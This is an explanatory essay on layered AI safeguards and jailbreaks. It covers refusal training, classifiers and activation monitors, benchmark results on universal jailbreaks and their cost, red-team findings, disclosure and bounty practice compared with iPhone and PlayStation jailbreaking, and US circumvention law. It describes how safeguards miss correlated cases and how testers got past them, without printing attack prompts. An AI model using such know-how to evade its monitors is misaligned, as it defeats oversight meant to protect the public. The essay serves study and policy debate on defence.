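OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards around a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. The first layer is refusal training, which OpenAI has been adjusting in favour of honest users. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests in OpenAI's advanced biology test, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%. Over the same period, the share of the most serious harmful requests that got an unsafe reply rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. A developer can accept that tradeoff more easily when refusal training is not the only safeguard.

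Those layers work during the conversation. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner compares the reply with OpenAI's rules and blocks it if the risk is high. Sol also has activation classifiers, which monitor the patterns of numbers inside the model as it writes. If those patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply until a separate check determines whether to stop it. It is harder for an attacker to disguise how the model processes a request than to disguise the request's wording.

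After the conversation, automated systems look for patterns across many exchanges that no single message would reveal. An account that crosses a risk threshold gets a closer review, sometimes by a person. OpenAI may then tighten the blocking for that account, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account.

This slower layer is useful because OpenAI estimates that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. As an invented example, if each of 50 steps had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, an attacker would get through all of them unflagged only about 8% of the time. But with a universal jailbreak the chances aren't independent, because a technique that has gotten past the safeguards once will probably get past them at the next step. OpenAI therefore worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work for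 a single task.

The layers can also miss the same cases. OpenAI tested its real-time monitoring on deliberately difficult cyber cases. Checks on the user's prompts caught 74.9% of them, checks on the model's output caught 79.8%, and the whole system caught 80.6%. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, together they should have caught about 95%. In biology the whole system caught 94.8%, which is also below the roughly 99% expected from independent checks. So the two checks mostly miss the same cases. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce this kind of overlap.

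### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
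| Benign | debugging, installing patches, investigating an incident | allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests. If the classifier's threshold were right where requests become dangerous, any trick that made a dangerous request look slightly safer would let it through. Anthropic set the threshold well short of that point, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only things that Anthropic would mostly have been happy to allow. Anthropic says the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 was of this minor kind.

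Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. The margin gives little protection against a universal jailbreak, which bypasses all of it. It also confuses public discussion, because a user who gets a harmless answer that falls within the margin can truthfully claim to have bypassed the safeguards.

### A thousand false alarms for each catch

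Because harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also blocks about 100,000 harmless requests, or roughly 1,000 for each harmful one it catches.

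Catching every harmful request would barely change this ratio. The developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.001% to get one false alarm per catch. The invented frequency of harmful requests seems plausible. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would break the company's rules on harassment, and harassment is presumably far more common than attempts to build a weapon.

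The arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI checks in two stages. If a second check with the same accuracy looks only at what the first one flagged, the 100,000 false alarms fall to about 1,000, and the system still catches 98 of the 100 harmful requests. The second check is slower and more expensive to run, but it has to read only about 1% of the traffic. Real systems won't do this well, because the harmless requests that reach the second check already looked suspicious, so it is more likely to flag them by mistake too.

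Both companies have made false positives less disruptive for users. When Anthropic blocks a request to Fable 5, it tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI lets users retry on a less capable model. A weaker model can usually fix a routine bug, but the fallback is less help to a security team that needs the stronger model.

In these accounts, neither company gives a false positive rate for all its traffic. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. It is hard to tell how much of that increase is added protection and how much is harmless activity being blocked, because we don't know how much of the activity was really harmful.

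### Testing four developers' models

These stacks of safeguards are recent. Anthropic described its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 and put them on Claude Opus 4 that May. The name refers to the "constitution", a written list of rules from which Anthropic generated the training examples. OpenAI added layered defences to its ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which used signals from inside the model.

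Developers' own figures usually compare a model with its predecessor, so they don't help readers compare companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on several companies' models in June and July 2026. The 1,500 attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combine publicly known techniques with a few of the researchers' own. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to test it, assembled the other 500.

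The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so they started with eight requests per area and dropped any attack that worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests with the same cutoff, and then on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for an area if it worked on at least 75% of that area's requests.

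Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal in at least one area against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 were against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 500 attacks the red-teamer chose succeeded far more often, 385 of them against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or against their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Random attacks cost an average of about $58 for each universal jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows Timm and colleagues' more careful estimate of the cost for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and stops after finding one universal jailbreak.

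| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

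The $14,200 figure is a statistical minimum for the cost of breaking the stronger models, not a price at which they are known to break. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such attacks work, and the researchers converted that limit into a cost. A larger test with no successes would have produced a higher figure, so the result depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried.

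The biology column may also undercount successful attacks. An automated grader decided whether each answer was harmful, and when people checked 600 of its decisions, they found it had missed a third of the true successes in biology. An attack that worked every time might therefore score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. Grading errors probably aren't the whole explanation, though. The grader also missed 27% of the successes in explosives, where the test still found plenty of universal jailbreaks, and the red-teamer's attacks produced ten in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 had none, so its developer seems to have improved that area. It didn't improve the others, where Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

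FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), slightly overstates the result. It describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but a jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count towards that figure, and none was universal in biology.

The graders also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. An attack that confuses a model enough to get past its refusals could also make its answers worse. OpenAI's testing suggests this offers little protection with current models. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of a set of cybersecurity tasks normally and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak OpenAI had found.

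Still, these problems don't come close to explaining a gap of 385 to zero. All four models are hosted, so all four developers could have used the same kinds of safeguards. Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reached a similar view by late 2025. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and that the large gains came from companies deliberately investing in safeguards. The same model could take five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, where its developer had invested in safeguards, and ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

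### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's test used only attacks fixed in advance, but a real attacker can read a refusal, revise the attack and try again. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt in this way because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, and they describe their standard as a minimum.

Leaving out attacks that adapt to a model's answers makes a big difference for some models. The benchmark *aiXamine* (2026) scored slightly older models out of 100 for resistance to both fixed and adaptive attacks. Grok 4.1 scored 99 against one fixed set and 38 against an adaptive attack. Gemini 3 fell from 95 to 20 and GPT-5 from 99 to 75, while Claude 4.5 fell only from nearly 100 to 96. FAR.AI's ranking of the developers would probably hold up in an adaptive test, but its clean results might not.

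The AI Security Institute's work shows that some safeguards don't hold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the institute found one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. It worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from confirming that the final version held.

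The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before its release on 9 July, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. Unlike outsiders, the testers could read OpenAI's exact rules and the safety reasoner's thinking, and could see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported jailbreaks before the release, and FAR.AI tested the model the following week, so the two results don't contradict each other. The institute still expects that more testing would find similar jailbreaks.

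Nobody has published a good measure of how much the inside view helped, but it must have saved the institute a great deal of guessing. A criminal group has to work without it, though it can spend months rather than the hours the institute spent.

OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks automatically. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU hours on this search, or about 80 years on a single chip. With the safeguards on, the best universal jailbreak it found at first let an attacker complete 10% of the cybersecurity tasks, and none after further fixes. That is a good result against one known attack, but weaker evidence about attacks OpenAI hasn't found, given what the institute managed in a few hours.

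The time experts need to jailbreak a model is a rough measure of progress, and in 2025 Davies reported that it had increased. The institute needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model, using an attack that was already public, and over seven hours for another released six months later, though it had still broken every model it tried. The times reported in 2026 are no longer than that, but they aren't really comparable, because the institute's attackers have also improved and it had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6, so progress hasn't necessarily stalled.

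### The newest models

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has much stronger refusal training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in normal use.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement over earlier GPT models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed tests specifically to break those earlier models, so they were bound to do badly. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in Astra's training. Astra also did better than its predecessors in a separate test against attackers that adapted over several turns and were quite unlike the ones it had trained against. This makes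 it more likely that the improvement is real and extends to new attacks.

The safeguards also now have to restrain more capable models. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests on a simulated company network that nobody had deliberately made vulnerable. Both models broke into it. The institute had turned off the cyber safeguards, so the tests measured what someone could gain by getting past them. A safeguard failure rate that was tolerable for an earlier model may be too high for these two.

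Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures on how often single attempts succeed, from tests that include conversations of several turns. It covers three models released in November. For requests about chemical weapons, 1.4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. These figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, because Gray Swan counted each harmful answer as a success, whereas FAR.AI counted techniques that worked on most of an area's requests.

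Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages got a model to break its rules. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 entrants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, but they averaged 133 successes each. Presumably many of them found a method that worked and reused it.

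The chemical weapons figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is a 1.4% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. Contestants can try that often without consequences. On an ordinary account, account reviews are meant to catch patterns like 50 requests for help with a chemical weapon, so the developer has a good chance of banning the user before or soon after the first success.

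## Who is told when a jailbreak is found, and what is it worth?

Someone who finds a way past a console's restrictions or a model's safeguards can report it to the vendor, publish it, sell it or keep it secret. Security researchers mostly favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and allows an agreed time to fix the flaw before publishing. Device jailbreakers rarely did this, because they didn't want the flaw fixed.

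### Publishing used up the flaw

When an iPhone jailbreak was released, Apple learned about the flaws it used on the same day as everyone else, because its engineers could download the program and take it apart. Jailbreakers therefore treated flaws as a limited supply and tried not to reveal two when one was enough. In October 2010, the Chronic Dev Team and its rival George Hotz each had a boot ROM exploit that worked on the iPhone 4. The team had announced a release date for its jailbreak, and Hotz released his, limera1n, just before that date. The team rebuilt its jailbreak around Hotz's exploit and kept its own in reserve.

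Timing mattered for the same reason. A jailbreak released shortly before a new phone gave Apple a chance to fix the flaw before the phone went on sale. If the hobbyists waited until just after the launch, the jailbreak worked on the new phone too. With a boot ROM flaw, waiting a few weeks could leave a whole generation of hardware open. For a similar reason, the console hacker TheFlow tried in 2026 to keep a PlayStation 5 flaw quiet until after the release of Grand Theft Auto VI.

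While a jailbreak team saved a flaw for the right moment, every owner of the device, including those who never jailbroke it, stayed exposed to anyone else who had found the flaw.

### How much to publish

The people who broke the PlayStation 3 made different choices about how much to publish. At a conference in December 2010, fail0verflow explained the signing mistake that exposed Sony's private keys, but later stressed that it had not published any keys. Hotz published the console's root key four days after the talk, as SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reports. He also invited the three console makers to get in touch if they wanted their next machine to be secure, adding that "it'd be fun to be on the other side".

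The group's restraint gained Sony a few days at most. A capable reader could work out the key from the explanation, but going from understanding the talk to signing software still took real work until Hotz published the key. With a language model, using a jailbreak often takes much less work, because a clear description may be all someone needs.

On 6 July 2011, Nicholas Allegra, known as comex, released JailbreakMe 3.0, which jailbroke an iPhone when its owner visited a web page and tapped a button. It used a flaw in how the phone displayed PDF files, and a criminal could have used the same flaw to attack people who visited a web page. To protect users, Allegra offered a fix for the flaw along with the jailbreak. Apple released its update nine days later.

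Owners had to install Allegra's fix through Cydia, which runs only on jailbroken phones, so for those nine days the safest way to use an iPhone's browser was arguably to jailbreak the phone first. Allegra had to rush the final version of the jailbreak because a tester had leaked it a few days early. Apple hired him as an intern that August.

By 2026 a free iPhone exploit could come from a commercial spyware vendor. *Новий невиправний недолік у чіпах Apple відкриває шлях до джейлбрейка iPhone* (Сизов, 2026) describes Paradigm Shift, the team behind the usbliter8 boot ROM exploit, as a Barcelona company that sells spyware and hacking tools to governments. Other companies that break into phones could build on its work if they had further flaws to combine with it.

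Chawake (2026) reports in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that in July a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing valuable trade secrets, and a judge ordered the iPhone exploit usbliter8 taken offline. The exploit had already been public for about a month, so the order can't have done much for owners of the affected phones. The trade-secret claim makes sense only if knowledge of a flaw is worth a lot of money.

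### The price of an iPhone exploit

Zerodium, a company that bought exploits from researchers and sold them to governments, began advertising a price for iPhone jailbreaks in 2015. Apple started paying for flaws a year later.

| Date | Buyer | Highest advertised reward |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million for a remote jailbreak of iOS 9 |
| August 2016 | Apple | $200,000, for invited researchers only |
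| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million for a remote jailbreak of iOS 10 |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million for a remote jailbreak that needs no action by the owner |
| August 2019 | Apple | $1 million, or $1.5 million for a flaw in a test version |
| June 2020 | Sony | $50,000 and up for a critical PlayStation 4 flaw |
| October 2025 | Apple | $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses |

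In 2016, a few weeks after Apple first offered rewards for reporting flaws, Zerodium advertised more than seven times as much. In 2017, several researchers told Vice that iPhone flaws were too valuable to report to Apple. Some also needed the flaws to study the rest of the system, so reporting one could end their own research. Apple opened its reward programme to everyone in 2019, and by October 2025 its top reward was ten times what it had been in 2016.

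These prices are all for the rarest kind of attack, which takes over a phone remotely. A hobbyist jailbreak that needed a cable and a willing owner would have sold for far less. But a remote attack also needs a kernel exploit, so a hobbyist who had only that part could still sell it.

The prices are only a rough guide to how hard the iPhone was to break, since they also depend on how many people are selling exploits. In September 2019 Zerodium offered more for an attack on Android than for one on the iPhone, and in May 2020 it temporarily stopped buying some kinds of iPhone exploit because researchers had sent it so many.

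### How sales starved the free jailbreaks

iDownloadBlog refers to Apple's bounties as "bribe money", which is unfair to a company trying to fix its own product, but the writer is right about the effect on hobbyists. If a researcher sold a flaw to a broker, the buyer kept it secret. If the researcher reported it to Apple, an update usually removed it before anyone could build a jailbreak around it.

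The hobbyists eventually got to use some of the reported flaws, because a researcher can publish the details once Apple has shipped a fix, and the flaw still works on phones that haven't installed it. So bounties prevented some free jailbreaks, delayed others and pushed them towards old software. The bounties can't have started the decline in jailbreaking, because searches for it peaked in 2012, three years before Zerodium's first offer.

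Hobbyists also reused some exploits built for spying. In August 2016 Apple fixed three flaws that the spyware Pegasus had used, and in December 2017 JailbreakMe 4.0 used the same three to jailbreak older iPhones that had not been updated. Kaspersky's account of the spyware used in Operation Triangulation later gave Dopamine 2's developers the missing part of their iOS 16 jailbreak.

Both free jailbreaks depended on an investigator catching a spy and deciding to publish. Hobbyists could do nothing to make that happen, and they got the exploit only after Apple had patched current software against it.

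### Sony's smaller bounty

Sony's $50,000 reward is a fortieth of Apple's current top reward. Sony can probably pay less because governments have little use for a hacked PlayStation, so Sony isn't bidding against spyware companies. It competes mostly with the finder's wish to run Linux, play copied games or be famous for the break.

Even a modest bounty can make it hard for several people to keep a flaw secret. TheFlow's plan for the PlayStation 5 flaw failed after two other people found the flaw and one of them, Jordy, reported it to Sony because he expected somebody else to do so for the reward. Bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so each person who knows about it has a reason to report it before the others, even if they would all have preferred to wait.

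### Reporting a jailbreak to a model developer

In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that such experiences are common and that outsiders have no reliable way to report jailbreaks.

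Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organisation that compared four developers' safeguards, and Barton-Cooper works for the research training programme MATS. Both would benefit from better reporting channels, but they have more direct experience of the existing ones than most critics do. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that developers dispute the severity of the problems it reports, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.

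Most developers offer no formal channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude them from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. A Gemini user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both, but neither option let them describe the method behind the answer or check whether Google had acted.

Google says that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a disclosure programme isn't the right tool. This argument has some force, because a software patch can remove a specific flaw, while a refusal is a learned tendency and blocking one prompt may leave many similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The classifier that Anthropic trained against one reported technique in June 2026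 supports their claim, although it also blocked more harmless requests. If a fix does take a long time, that also seems a reason to hear about the problem early.

OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Researchers traditionally agree to keep quiet about a software flaw for a few months, but neither agreement has a comparable time limit.

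The agreements also cause a problem when one technique works on several companies' models. A researcher who reports it to OpenAI may not be free to warn Anthropic, or vice versa. Under the old practice, the researcher could privately tell every affected vendor while the fix was under way.

The developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A developer that accepts a report as a universal jailbreak may have to pay for it and admit that its safeguards failed, which gives it reason to grade the report lower. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a shared severity scale in November 2026. A shared scale would make unfair grading easier to see, though developers might still apply it themselves.

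Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits adds to developers' silence, because acknowledging a report creates a record that could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they give no case of a developer ignoring a report for that reason, and a small, overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Researchers face legal uncertainty too, since looking for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

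### The case for secrecy

AI developers have better reasons to want jailbreaks kept secret than Sony did in 2010. A jailbroken PlayStation 3 cost Sony sales, but a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons could help someone kill people, and whoever copies the answers keeps them after the developer blocks the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks.

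Vetting is useful because a biology bounty invites strangers to try to extract dangerous information. The developer needs some idea of who they are and a promise that they won't share what they get.

Some details of a jailbreak can still be unsafe to publish after a fix. If the developer has blocked one version of an attack, a full account may help somebody find another. This is less of a concern for an ordinary software flaw, which is usually gone once the vendor corrects the code.

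These arguments justify keeping the prompts and the harmful answers secret, perhaps indefinitely, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the fix took. It's hard to see what a terrorist would gain from learning that a fix took three weeks, for example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

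Anthropic already accepts more openness for cybersecurity than for biology. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company set up a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can send a report without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other vendors about the technique. The channel pays nothing, while the biology programme may pay a reward but requires researchers to stay silent with no end date.

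Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government had intervened. The timing supports them. A more innocent explanation is that defenders can patch software against an attack they have read about, but can't protect people from a pathogen in the same way. Anthropic may have had both reasons.

Strict terms can also drive away the people a bounty is meant to attract. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that entrants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their reports, and would still have to keep quiet. One commenter who worked in the field wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has made the same objection to NDAs in ordinary security programmes. Some people put off by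 these terms will publish their jailbreaks on social media instead, where developers and attackers learn of them at the same time.

### What developers pay for

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with weapons. In July OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten of the company's biology and chemistry questions. Apple's top reward for an iPhone attack is $2 million, 80 times as much.

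A spyware company will pay for an iPhone exploit because it can use it quietly for months. A jailbreak of a hosted model passes through the developer's servers every time somebody uses it, so each use risks exposing it. The buyer also can't be sure that the next safeguard update won't block it. Both risks should keep the price down, even for a jailbreak that is hard to find.

Still, a $25,000 reward may be too little for the best-defended models. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,200 per area, and an outsider who spends that much and then comes second may get nothing. Finding one in Grok 4.5 cost about $100 to $200 in most areas, so paying $25,000 for every finding would bankrupt the programme before it improved the model. A developer with weak safeguards should spend the money on improving them first.

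Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

The large reward increases in 2026 were for ordinary security flaws in the software around the models. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised the reward for a critical flaw in products such as ChatGPT and Codex to as much as $30,000. An exceptional finding can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a clear report and past contributions. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

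A flaw of this kind might let an attacker read other customers' conversations, but it does not make the model more likely to explain how to build a weapon. Apple follows the same tradition with its AI servers. It paid the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute, the system that runs AI requests too demanding for an iPhone (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). A headline about a six-figure "AI bug bounty" is therefore weak evidence of what a jailbreak is worth.

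Ordinary software flaws have established reporting channels, but even these don't guarantee a quick repair. The security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that vendors had fixed the five flaws Alt Security had made public, while many of those it had reported privately remained unfixed. Researchers often publish after a fix, so the public flaws may have been the older ones. But the pattern would also fit the traditional argument for setting a deadline after which researchers publish, which is that publicity makes vendors act faster.

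### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to pass jailbreak reports from finders to developers. It would accept reports all year, check who was submitting them and grade the reports by one published standard with the help of outside specialists. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time and set a deadline for the fix. After the deadline, the finder could publish a suitable account and receive credit and a bounty funded by the developers. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

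The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled software flaws since 1988, is the model for disclosure. It passes a report to all the affected vendors, helps them coordinate and normally publishes after 45 days, so no single vendor can keep the finding secret.

CERT/CC has already tried this with language models. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that affected several companies' chatbots, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). David Kuszmar, a researcher who worked with CERT/CC, wrote about a larger set in July 2026 (Kuszmar, 2026, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*). He found that his techniques worked on nearly all the major models, and called on developers to slow deployment and be more open.

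Kuszmar had reported one of the two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked it "resolved". iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports his claim that the same prompts still worked on Claude a few days before Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026. He also says that Anthropic didn't answer his messages. This is one researcher's account, and the answers he obtained may be less harmful than those Anthropic's strongest classifiers are meant to stop.

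If he is right, the clearinghouse model has a weakness that better NDAs won't fix. A software vendor can usually show that a corrected version no longer contains a flaw, but a developer that retrains or replaces a model may bring back a weakness it had dealt with before. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would therefore have to keep testing old reports against new models, as well as passing reports on. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an obvious target for theft.

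Disclosure deadlines are even harder to apply to open-weight models. A deadline gives the vendor time to repair the product, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 along with a $500,000 challenge for people who found and reported new risks. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks for new models, posted one for gpt-oss almost at once instead of submitting it privately. A private report would have helped OpenAI with its next model, but it could not have led to a fix for the copies of gpt-oss already downloaded.

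Some channels for reporting AI flaws now exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. In August SANS, a security training organisation, described a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange from an alliance of more than 120 organisations set up by the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the proposal, an independent body would collect reports of AI incidents and near misses in confidence and warn the people affected. Both FLARE-AI and the exchange depend on developers choosing to take part. The Frontier Model Forum also has an agreement that lets Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share such information with one another, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

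### Pliny keeps one back

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but declined to publish it, saying they feared that publication would lead to bans on models. A year earlier, Pliny had published a gpt-oss jailbreak within a day or so.

The fear was reasonable, because a report of a much narrower jailbreak had taken Fable 5 offline the month before. Pliny wanted to keep the model available, whereas iPhone hackers kept exploits secret so that Apple wouldn't fix them. The hackers could expect the phone to stay on sale whatever they published.

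Others cannot easily assess a claim like this. A jailbreak its finder never shows anyone might be universal or narrow, or might have stopped working after the next update. If it was real, secrecy prevented criminals from copying it, but it also left the developer without the information needed to block it, and somebody less scrupulous could find the same technique. A government that suspends models in response to published jailbreaks may therefore get fewer published jailbreaks without getting safer models. A confidential channel would have addressed Pliny's stated concern better than publishing or silence, provided that a report made through it could not itself lead to a ban.

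## What does the law allow?

Fear of lawsuits and bans keeps some people from reporting or publishing a jailbreak. The actual risk depends on what they jailbroke and what they did afterwards. US law allows owners to jailbreak an iPhone but, in most circumstances, not a PlayStation. Supplying a jailbreaking tool for either device is riskier than using one. Jailbreaking a hosted language model from one's own account probably doesn't violate copyright law, but it usually violates the developer's terms of use.

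### The act and the tool

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998, when copyright owners feared that people would make perfect copies of digital works on a vast scale. One part forbids bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. A phone's operating system is a copyrighted work, so someone who jailbreaks their own phone can break this rule without copying anything.

Other parts of the law ban supplying tools, which the law calls "trafficking" in them. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) describes one ban for products that defeat access locks and another for products that defeat locks against copying.

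Every three years the Librarian of Congress can suspend the ban on circumvention for particular kinds of work, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. According to the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hamper lawful uses over the next three years. The Librarian also considers the effect on teaching and research, and on the market for the works. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

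The NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* criticises the exemption procedure for requiring a second permission for uses that copyright law already allows. That permission can also lapse, as it did in 2012, when the Librarian of Congress ended the exemption for unlocking newly bought phones to use on other carriers. Congress restored it in 2014 after a public campaign.

The Librarian cannot suspend the bans on tools. An exemption therefore protects an owner who jailbreaks a phone, but not necessarily the person who wrote the program the owner used. Few owners can write an exploit, so the exemption would be nearly useless if vendors strictly enforced the tool ban. A permanent exception for making independently written programs work together may protect some toolmakers, but courts have read it narrowly. In practice, Apple took no legal action against the free jailbreaks, and millions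 of people downloaded evasi0n without anyone going to court over it.

### Why phones won and consoles lost

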